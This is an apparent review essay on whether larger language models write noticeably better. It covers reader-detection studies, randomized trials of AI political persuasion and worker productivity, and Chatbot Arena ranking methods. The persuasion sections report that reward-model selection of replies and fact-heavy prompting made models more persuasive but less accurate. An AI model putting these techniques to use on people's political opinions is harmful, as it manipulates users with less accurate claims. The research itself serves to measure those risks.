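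With longer articles of about 500 words, readers again got 52% right on GPT-3, the largest model, compared with 88% on the bad model.

nost had a theory about figures like 52%. They didn't mean that readers were straining to find tiny clues in every article. Most samples looked like ordinary news, and once in a while one gave itself away completely. The results for single articles don't support this. The GPT-3 article that readers found easiest to identify fooled 39% of them, and the hardest fooled 88%. If one of the articles had collapsed in a way that everybody noticed, its figure would have been close to 100%.

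Perhaps GPT-3 rarely became incoherent within 200 words, but readers also overlooked a lot. In the article that was easiest to identify as machine-written, the actor Joaquin Phoenix has worn a paper bag over his head to an awards ceremony, and a television presenter tells him three times in a row that he can change his mind. Nearly four in ten readers thought a person had written it.

### What readers look at

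In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why readers did so badly. They recruited 780 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks. Each person rated five passages of at least 100 words on a scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The passages were stories, local news or recipes. The machine-generated ones came from GPT-3 or the largest GPT-2 model, both run with the same prompts and settings.

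| Type of text | Correct, GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Correct, GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| News | 57% | 51% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% |
| All | 57.9% | 49.9% |

Stories show the biggest change, perhaps partly because the human stories set a low standard. They came from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, and nobody had filtered them for quality. That GPT-3 matches these stories doesn't mean it can match a published author.

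Clark and colleagues sorted a sample of 150 explanations that readers in the GPT-3 groups gave for judging a text human or machine-written. About 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and only 25% concerned what the text said. These readers were looking for clumsy English, which GPT-3 seldom wrote. Some took a grammatical error as a sign of a machine, while others took it as a sign of a person. About two-thirds of all guesses in the GPT-3 groups were "human". Readers were nearly as confident about GPT-3 as about GPT-2, even though their accuracy had fallen to chance.

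Another 1,170 people got brief training first. Written advice about what to look for raised accuracy on GPT-3 to 52%, side-by-side comparisons of human and machine passages raised it to 53%, and three practice passages with the answers explained raised it to 55%. Only the last improvement was statistically significant, and only when stories, news and recipes were combined. After the practice passages, half of the reasons people gave concerned content, twice the earlier share, and people were more willing to suspect a machine.

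Whether readers notice a difference therefore depends partly on the readers. The untrained group's 49.9% accuracy alone might lead one to conclude that GPT-3 wrote just like a person, but three examples were enough to expose a small difference. Tests like this also become less informative once accuracy reaches 50%, because a model could write better without accuracy falling further. Accuracy falls below 50% only if readers label the model's text as human more often than they do text written by people.

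### Finding the join

In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) made a game of detecting generated text. A ten-sentence passage begins with human writing and switches to a model's continuation at a random point. Players see one sentence at a time and stop when they think the model has taken over. They earn five points for stopping at the first generated sentence, one fewer for each sentence they are late, and nothing for stopping early.

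The players were 241 students in an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania. Dugan and colleagues removed rounds by students who had found ways to collect points without reading, which left 21,646 guesses. Players found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time and averaged 2.08 points, compared with 10% and 1.31 points by chance.

On stories, players averaged 2.26 points when the smallest GPT-2 had written the continuation and 1.65 when the largest had, losing most of their advantage over guessing. Model size had a statistically clearer effect than any other factor in the study, including the type of text and the decoding rule. Because both models came from the same family and used the same settings, this is one of the cleaner demonstrations that readers notice model size.

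In the same study, Dugan and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 on 500,000 recipes, which reduced its perplexity on new recipes from 8.98 to 4.78. Its loss fell by 0.63 nats per token, about three times the drop that the corrected scaling law predicts when a model grows from 1 to 10 billion parameters. Yet the fine-tuned model's recipes did not fool players more often. Players scored 2.18 on these recipes and 2.00 on the original model's, so the fine-tuned model's recipes were, if anything, slightly easier to spot.

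Dugan and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had already learned enough about recipes that the extra training made little difference. Another possibility is that the training mostly improved predictions of things like layout, units and stock phrases, while players were checking whether the steps came in a sensible order, such as cracking eggs before whisking them. Either way, the extra training greatly reduced the loss on recipes, but players detected no benefit.

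A second round compared GPT-3 with the largest GPT-2 and found no significant difference. On recipes GPT-3 did slightly worse, with players scoring 1.60 on its text and 1.36 on GPT-2's. Clark and colleagues had found a large difference, and Dugan and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to the game, where players see one sentence at a time and so have less context than readers who see a whole passage. The scores are also a crude measure, since players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5 even when the passage switched to a completely unrelated news article instead of a model's continuation.

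One group of students got course credit for taking part and didn't improve over time. Another got credit in proportion to its points, along with a guide to common machine errors, and did improve. Players who gave bad grammar as their reason averaged 1.78 points, while those who pointed to irrelevance, contradiction or a lapse of common sense averaged about 2.5.

### Which errors go away

In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) asked readers to mark what was wrong with a text rather than say who wrote it. Their scheme, Scarecrow, has ten labels. Eight are for errors, such as incoherence or bad arithmetic, and two are for technical jargon and claims that need looking up, which slow a reader down but aren't errors. The readers were paid to take a training course, which they had to pass before taking part.

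Each model wrote one paragraph from the first sentence of a news article, and ten workers marked each paragraph without knowing its source. The table gives the average number of passages a worker marked per paragraph, counting all ten labels. Every model used the same decoding settings.

| Writer | Parameters | Marks per paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 3.8 |
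| Grover-Mega, trained on news | 1.5 billion | 3.8 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.0 |
| Human journalists | n/a | 2.9 |

The near-tie in the last two rows is misleading, because the journalists collected the most marks for jargon and checkable claims, which are normal in news. When Dou and colleagues looked at the share of text that each label covered, they found several patterns:

- Factual mistakes, lapses of common sense and incoherence kept declining up to GPT-3.
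- Grammar errors, bad arithmetic and wandering off the subject showed no further improvement from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3, although grammar did improve when the researchers counted errors instead of measuring their length.
- Self-contradiction and repetition were worse in some of the larger models than in the smallest.

That last pattern is the best evidence in the dispute between nost and janus. GPT-2 Small rarely contradicted itself because so much of its text was incoherent or off the subject that it made few clear statements to contradict. GPT-2 also repeated words within a phrase, as in "starting to start", while GPT-3 rephrased the same idea for several sentences. GPT-3's errors were the kind a muddled human writer might make, which supports janus.

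It doesn't refute nost, whose worst examples came from much longer samples. These paragraphs had at most 145 tokens, so a model that collapses after 300 tokens would look fine in them. Workers rated the severity of each error, and weighting the results by severity didn't change the models' ranking, but that doesn't show whether GPT-3's average error was milder than GPT-2's.

Decoding settings mattered as much as size. When GPT-3 always chose the most probable next token, errors covered a larger share of its text than of GPT-2 XL's, even though GPT-3 has a hundred times as many parameters. When the researchers kept that rule but added a penalty for reusing words, errors covered no larger a share of GPT-3's text than of the text the journalists wrote. They varied the settings only for GPT-3, so a small model might also have done much better with equally careful settings.

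The apparent tie between GPT-3 and journalists arose partly because workers who expected to find errors also marked them in clean prose. One of the researchers reread 160 of the marked errors and judged that 48% of those in GPT-3's best text were real, compared with 9% of those in the human articles. After this correction, GPT-3 made roughly five times as many real errors as the journalists. The correction rests on one person's judgement, but it suggests that as text improves, ordinary readers increasingly mark things that aren't wrong, which makes further gains from size harder to detect.

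### A recent test within one family

Few newer studies compare several sizes of one model family with live users. Volf and Frederiksen (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence*, did so with a talking robot face on a laptop screen. Nineteen people each had three open-ended, two-minute conversations, one each with Qwen3-VL models of 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, in random order. They rated each conversation and then ranked the three for enjoyment, naturalness, intelligence and humour. They showed no significant preference for the largest model on any of these four qualities.

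A sample of 19 people can rule out very little. Suppose 70% of people prefer the 30-billion-parameter model to the 4-billion one. In a simple vote, at least 15 of the 19 would have to choose the larger model for the result to be statistically significant, and that would happen only about 28% of the time. The study used ratings and rankings rather than a vote, so its exact odds differ, but it could easily have missed a preference that a company would care about.

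The set-up also gave little opportunity for the larger model's advantages to show. All three models were instructed to keep replies under two sentences, so none had to sustain a long passage, which is where nost thought size helped most. Each model kept the same face colour throughout, so a preference for one colour could have influenced the rankings. The 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so its computation per word is closer to the smallest model's than its name suggests. This probably explains why it replied faster than the 8-billion model, in 2.3 seconds instead of 2.7.

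Participants who used AI more often tended to rank the largest model higher for intelligence. Volf and Frederiksen treat this result as exploratory, and with 19 participants it could be due to chance, but it agrees with what Clark and colleagues found about practice. Volf and Frederiksen reasonably conclude that small models may be good enough for a brief chat with a service robot, though they say longer conversations or real tasks might favour the larger ones.

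### What became of the forecast

In 2021 nost predicted that future language models would be useful but banal. They would automate routine language work, but nost wrote that they "won't be 'smart' in any way that GPT-3 is not". They would produce more text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but this would have few results, and they would stay weaker at reasoning than at their other skills.

nost had written that skills almost never appear suddenly as models grow, but before publication added a note about contrary evidence from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. In the organisers' preliminary results for four tasks, performance improved smoothly on two and abruptly on the other two, at around 100 billion parameters. A later commenter on the essay added that Google's PaLM, which has about 500 billion parameters, seemed to jump on about a quarter of the tasks. As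 with other apparent jumps, some of these may come from the scoring, and a sudden improvement isn't necessarily a new kind of ability.

The prediction about reasoning was more clearly wrong. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. nost's distinction between reasoning and text that merely sounds like it is a weak objection here, because text that merely sounds like a proof doesn't prove a theorem.

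This doesn't show that size alone was responsible, because the systems of 2026 have also had extensive reinforcement learning, and they often work through a problem at length, or try it many times, before answering. nost was predicting what would happen if developers made models like GPT-3 bigger. A fair test of that prediction would require a very large model trained only to continue text.

Training that improves reasoning doesn't necessarily improve prose, either. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared two DeepSeek models of the same size, V3 and R1. R1 has extra training in reasoning. Seven people read 20 pairs of texts, and most of the readers preferred V3 overall. The estimated preference for R1 was 42.9%, but with only 140 judgements from seven readers, this is compatible with no preference. The same readers found GPT-5 more engaging than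 the older GPT-4o in 58.6% of comparisons, and in 65.0% when GPT-5 used its high reasoning setting, but the two models differ in far more than reasoning.

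## Randomised trials of model size on opinions and work

Readers' judgements of a text depend on what they know to look for. Randomised trials avoid this problem. Researchers randomly assign each participant a model, then measure something the text was meant to achieve, such as a change of opinion or a finished translation. Participants don't have to judge the prose or know which model wrote it.

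In *Project Deal* (2026), a pilot at the AI company Anthropic, AI agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In two of four parallel markets, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet employees rated the deals about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint. Of the 28 who had each model once, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

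Random assignment makes the groups of people in a trial comparable, but the models they use may still differ in training as well as size. Only some of the trials below held training constant, which is necessary to isolate the effect of size.

### Single political messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults. Twenty-two were open base models from five families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The team gave all 22 the same fine-tuning, on 10,000 general examples of instructions and good responses. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had their developers' own post-training, and their sizes are not public.

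Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college, for a total of 720 messages. Participants read one message, or none if they were in the control group, and then rated their agreement with the position. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between the two groups, in percentage points.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.87. One such unit is a 2.72-fold increase in size, so more familiar steps are easier to read:

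- doubling the parameters adds 1.26 × ln 2 = 0.87 points;
- multiplying them by ten adds 1.26 × ln 10 = 2.9 points, with an interval of 1.5 to 4.3.

The trend held when Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for differences between model families and when they left out the smallest model, whose messages readers often recognised as machine-written. It varied by issue and was steeper for privatising veterans' healthcare than for ending affirmative action.

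Comparisons between individual models are much noisier. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, and no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by human researchers. But each model wrote only 30 messages, and their effects varied a good deal, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of a point or two between two models.

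### Why the larger models persuaded more

The team looked for features of the messages that might explain the trend. They gave each message a "task completion" score out of 3, with one point each for being mostly in correct English, being about the assigned issue, and arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less had no persuasive effect, and the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Message length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language did not significantly predict how persuasive a model was.

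When Hackenburg and colleagues added the task completion score to their regression, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. As a hypothetical example, suppose every usable message moves opinion by 8 points, whichever model wrote it, and an unusable one does nothing. A small model that produces a usable message half the time averages 4 points, and a large one that always does so averages 8. The large model appears twice as persuasive, but the estimated effect of size falls to zero once the regression includes the share of usable messages.

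If that is what happened, the larger models failed less often but didn't argue better, which is close to what nost thought about GPT-2 and GPT-3. It would also suggest a limit, since GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already got the maximum score of 3.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the trend. The team hadn't planned the analysis in advance or randomised task completion. Task completion also rises with model size across just 24 models, which makes their effects hard to separate. Better arguments could have contributed too, if the models that stayed on topic also argued better. An earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), stated that size seemed to increase persuasiveness "only to the extent" that it improved task completion. The published version says that coherence and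 consistency "may mediate" the advantage, and the design doesn't support a stronger claim.

### Steady gains or diminishing returns?

The title changed as well, from a "log scaling law" to "diminishing returns", although the data and the slope of 1.26 stayed the same. Both descriptions are accurate. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds 2.9 points, whether from 1 to 10 billion or from 10 to 100 billion. But the first step takes 9 billion extra parameters and the second takes 90 billion, so the gain per extra billion falls from 0.32 points to 0.03.

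The gain per parameter matters when deciding whether a bigger model is worth its cost, but the gain per tenfold increase is more useful for forecasting, because developers have tended to multiply training compute each year rather than add a fixed amount. A logarithmic curve also implies more benefit from further scaling than the loss curve, on which each tenfold increase in parameters brings less than half the gain of the one before.

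A stronger claim is that each tenfold increase in model size adds less than the one before. Hackenburg and colleagues compared several curves and found that a log-logistic curve, which rises and then levels off at a ceiling, fit best. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, whereas the plain logarithmic curve predicts a gain of 2.9 points. They say that a power law, which they also tried, could imply gains of as much as 5 points for much larger models.

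These curves fit the data almost equally well. When the team predicted each model's result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic one and 1.51 for the power law. The shape at the top of the range also depends on the team's guess that GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had 300 billion parameters each. Unconfirmed reports put them at around 1.7 trillion, which would make the levelling-off more pronounced.

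### Political conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, replaced the single message with a live conversation in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants in the main groups discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. They rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. GPT-4o moved opinion 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved it 52% further. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

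This time the researchers measured size by training compute. They fine-tuned one group of open models for conversation in the same way, and used the other models as their developers had released them.

| Models | Gain per tenfold compute (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Same post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

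The middle row is the best estimate of the effect of scale, and it is clearly above zero. The interval in the last row is wide enough to include the other two estimates, and differences in post-training could be hiding the effect, so that row doesn't show that scale stops mattering in commercial models.

These figures are gains per tenfold increase in training compute, whereas the 2.9 points in the single-message trial is the gain per tenfold increase in parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training tokens. If developers hold the amount of training text constant, ten times the parameters needs ten times the compute, and the gain is 1.83 points. If they increase the text in proportion, it needs a hundred times the compute, and the gain is about 3.7 points. The single-message result lies between the two. That trial also included much smaller models,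 some of which could hardly stay on topic, and this probably made its slope steeper. In both trials, larger models persuaded more, but the results can't show whether size matters more in conversation than in a single message.

Post-training could matter more than a large difference in compute. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points, compared with 10.51 for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 for Grok 3, although outside estimates put those two models' training compute at about 5 and 12 times GPT-4o's. The same version beat an August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute that difference to post-training because they believe the two versions are equal in scale. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to gain 3.5 points from scale.

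### Choosing replies and imitating them

OpenAI does not publish what it changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, so Hackenburg and colleagues ran their own tests of post-training for persuasion. They used two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, and tried two methods, separately and together.

The first method was imitation. The team fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

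The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points on average. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

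Selection didn't change the small model's parameters, so that model must already have been able to write the more persuasive replies, at least some of the time. But the system that reached 9 points also needed a much larger model to choose the replies, and thousands of earlier conversations to train that larger model.

The method helped commercial models much less, adding an average of 0.63 points across two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is because these models' replies were more alike, so choosing among them made less difference.

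Imitation may have failed because the models had little left to learn from examples of ordinary persuasive talk. The single-message team had found something similar in a pilot with 2,325 people. Three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from a different public dataset, were about as persuasive as the version Meta had post-trained extensively. The datasets covered general tasks, so the model is unlikely to have learned most of what it knew about American policy from them.

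### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive conversations were full of factual claims. Of eight prompting strategies, the most effective was telling the model to present facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving models information about the participant to tailor their arguments added only 0.43 points.

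Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, to assess 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was right in 62% of its claims when told to use facts, and in 78% under other prompts.
- That version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 points lower than that of the August 2024 version.
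- Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

False claims didn't seem to cause the extra persuasion. When the team told the 405-billion-parameter model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts probably runs short of true ones.

Among models with the same post-training, by contrast, larger ones were reliably more accurate as well as more persuasive. A trial that measured only opinion would have missed the gain in accuracy, and would have counted the March 2025 version of GPT-4o as a straightforward improvement on the August one.

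### Newer models, tested in the United States

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two similar experiments on the minimum wage and university tuition for illegal immigrants, with 19,145 people and seven newer models. In the first experiment, chatbots raised the share of people supporting lower tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots' advantage may come partly from the format, since the video lasted a minute at most and the median conversation had seven turns.

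The developers don't disclose the models' sizes, so the experiments can't measure the effect of size, but they do show how much a comparison between models can depend on the prompt. The second experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, each with a plain instruction to persuade and with the fact-heavy prompt from the British study.

| Model | Plain prompt (points) | Fact-heavy prompt (points) |
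|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged over both prompts, Claude came first and Grok last, as in the first experiment. But GPT-5 came first under the plain prompt and last under the prompt that had worked best in Britain, so testing it only with the second prompt would have underestimated it by almost half. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points, although GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in the first experiment.

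Chen and colleagues conclude that recent advances in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that an older model, Claude 3.5, was only as persuasive as campaign advertisements in an earlier study. Nobody randomly assigned participants to the old model or the new ones, so the improvement could partly reflect differences between the studies.

### Translators

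In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the economist Ali Merali used the same kind of design to study paid work. Merali recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one short text without help, then five more with one of 13 models or, in the control group, without AI. Three experienced translators graded every translation on a seven-point scale, and participants earned a bonus for an average grade of 6 or more.

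For each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, translators finished 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.25 points and their earnings per minute rose by 16.1%. A second regression, which uses the logarithm of time, gives a smaller saving of about 9%. Translators who had been slower on the unaided text saved 21.1% per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the faster ones.

The models spanned little more than a hundredfold range of compute. They also came from different developers, so the trend can't be attributed to compute alone.

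### Consultants, analysts and managers

A year later, Merali (2025) tested longer and more varied tasks in a second paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took 26 minutes on average, such as evaluating contracts, interpreting test results and revising reports. Merali again randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of 13 models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's pay.

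On self-contained analysis and writing tasks, people working alone averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. Merali also had 11 models complete these tasks without human help, and graders marked the answers by the same standard. The table compares the trends in both trials, with approximate intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Work | Change in grade per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
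|---|---|---|
| Translations by people with AI | +0.25 | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Business tasks, model alone | +0.51 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| Business tasks, people with AI | −0.03 | −0.33 to 0.27 |

The models' unaided answers improved with compute, and the best averaged a grade of more than 6. Work that people did with AI stayed near 4.3 whichever model they used. People improved on the answers of a weak model, which earned about 3.5 on its own, but submitted worse work than the strongest models produced alone.

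The contrast is probably real, since even the top of the interval for people with AI is only about half the estimated trend for the models alone. But the intervals are too narrow, because they were calculated as if every graded answer were independent, and answers from the same model tend to resemble one another. The trend for the models alone comes from 109 answers by 11 models.

The evidence on speed is much weaker. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 6.3% reduction in task time, but the interval runs from a reduction of about 16% to an increase of about 6%. Merali also reports that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. That calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so the trend combines the benefit of newer models with the benefit of having any model. The paper uses the same 8% to attribute 56% of the gain to compute and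 44% to better algorithms.

Having any model raised average earnings per minute by 81%, excluding bonuses. The average time taken fell by only 143 seconds from more than 20 minutes, and this drop was not statistically significant. The two figures can both be right if some participants finished very quickly, because a few very fast submissions can greatly raise average earnings per minute.

All these tasks were short, and participants used a text chat without the tools that AI agents now have. The trial therefore provides little evidence about projects that last for days, or about systems that do most of the work themselves.

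### Why better models might not improve the finished work

Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only if it isn't much better than what they could write themselves, and that they lower an excellent draft towards their own standard. The paper also suggests that people may stop working once the result seems good enough. If so, a better model should save them time instead of raising their grades, but the time estimates are too imprecise to show whether it did.

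Participants may not have had an excellent draft to work from, though both explanations assume they did. The unaided models answered the task directly, while participants chose what to ask. Someone who asked for a few paragraphs, or described the task loosely, might never have seen an answer good enough for a 6.

A later experiment makes this plausible. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), people or AI models gave instructions to a model trying to reproduce a target layout. The teams with a person giving instructions ended further from the target, mainly because they got the proportions of individual elements wrong. People described the layout a piece at a time, while most of the models described nearly all of it in their first message. The experiment had no teams of two people, so the difficulty might lie in putting proportions into words or in how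 models interpret those words.

People also differ in how well they use AI. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. The model helped on average, but people who were weak at drawing out, filtering and checking its answers gained little or even did worse. Prior knowledge and university grades didn't predict who would gain. If many of Merali's participants were also weak in these skills, a stronger model might have made little difference to their work, although Anand and Idan did not compare models of different sizes.

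The translators' results show that people don't always cancel out the benefits of a better model. A translator can paste in the whole source text, which gives the model nearly all the information required for the task. A manager has to explain what the report is for, choose which parts of the answer to keep and judge whether the figures are right, so a better model's advantage can be lost at more points.

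## Why people's verdicts and benchmark scores disagree

Trials of persuasion and paid work are slow and expensive, so most claims that one model is better than another are based on benchmark scores or preference votes. The two usually agree. When they conflict, either can be wrong, and sometimes the votes and scores come from different versions of the model.

### How often they agree

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, compared people's verdicts with benchmark scores within one model family. They scored four Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 160 benchmarks. They also paid 2,104 people to compare the models' replies with GPT-3.5's on about 11,000 single requests and 2,000 longer conversations. For most kinds of request, people judged the models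 with higher benchmark scores more favorably.

For five kinds of prompt, higher benchmark scores did not go with higher ratings from people. On safety and on two sets of prompts designed to draw out dishonest or harmful replies, people gave lower ratings to the models with higher benchmark scores. More capable models may be easier to steer into bad replies, or the safety tests may be poor. On open questions and on help with language, such as making a sentence friendlier, people's ratings were unrelated to most of the benchmarks.

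Four models are very few for testing whether measures agree. Two unrelated measures would rank four models in the same order by chance one time in 24, and Schaeffer and colleagues examined 8,800 pairs of measures. Any two measures that improve between 7 and 70 billion parameters will also correlate, because both rise with model size. The study is good evidence that people and benchmarks agree about models from the same family that differ greatly in size, but much weaker evidence that they agree about similar models from rival developers, which is the comparison people usually argue over.

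People's verdicts also depend on how researchers ask for them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, had people judge stories by human writers and by four sizes of GPT-3. Based on earlier work, they expected five preferences, including one for each model over the next smaller one. When people rated single stories from 1 to 5 and the researchers averaged the ratings, only two of the five appeared. The two largest models came out level, and the largest beat the human writers. When people instead read samples from two sources and estimated how likely they were to prefer one over the other, all five appeared.

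Average ratings can mislead because one person's 4 may be another's 2, and the step from 1 to 2 may feel bigger than the step from 4 to 5. A researcher with only the averages would have concluded that readers didn't notice the last increase in model size. But the count of five rests on the assumption that larger models write better stories, so the experiment can't also prove it.

### From votes to a ranking

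The best-known source of preference votes is Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023. Visitors type a prompt, read two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site's operators, who have gone by the names LMSYS, LMArena and Arena, turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for rating competitors who haven't all faced one another. It gives each model a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one beats the other:

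P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

Suppose voters compare models A and B 1,000 times and choose A 640 times. The odds in A's favour are 640 to 360, or 1.78 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and 400 × 0.25 is 100, so A's score is 100 points above B's. If B beats a third model, C, equally often, C's score is 100 points below B's. The formula then predicts that A will beat C in 76% of votes, even if nobody has compared them.

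With hundreds of models, the operators use a computer to find the set of scores that makes all the recorded votes most probable. The method is sound if the votes are a fair sample and preferences are consistent, so that when people prefer model A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C.

A lead of 100 points means that voters choose the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. It doesn't measure how much worse the losing answers were, and they may have been slightly duller or badly wrong. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that people might reasonably prefer the model that wins fewer than half of its comparisons if the other model occasionally fails catastrophically.

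### Correcting for length and formatting

In 2024 the operators noticed that GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and the Claude models surprisingly low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether presentation was the reason by adding four features to the calculation: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. The operators then estimated how much each feature raised the chance of winning, and scored the models as if their answers had looked alike.

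| Model | Rank, all prompts | After correction | Rank, hard prompts | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Length mattered far more than the other features, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists, the next largest. If LMSYS scaled the features by their standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one wins about 56% of the time.

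The correction matters for judging the effect of size. Before it, voters had placed two models sold as "mini" level with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but both fell well below Llama once it was applied. The mini models' longer, better-formatted answers had apparently hidden part of the difference.

But the correction may remove too much. LMSYS acknowledges that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right, and the calculation then counts some real quality as style. Only an experiment that deliberately varies length can separate the effect of length from that of quality. The operators later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues), again using votes already cast.

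### Choosing which version to enter

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused the site of favouring large developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete there. The team found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

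Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the reported result, even if all the versions are identical. If each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way, its standard error is about 10 points, and the highest of 27 such scores will, on average, be about 20 points too high by chance.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by entering two identical copies of an 8-billion-parameter model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, and a 17-point lead implies a win rate of only 52.4%. But the complaint was that a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this noise.

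LMArena and Singh and colleagues also disagreed about how much a developer could gain by testing several versions. Singh and colleagues reported the result of their simulation inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It also denied favouritism, saying that its published policy let any developer test as many versions as the site could handle.

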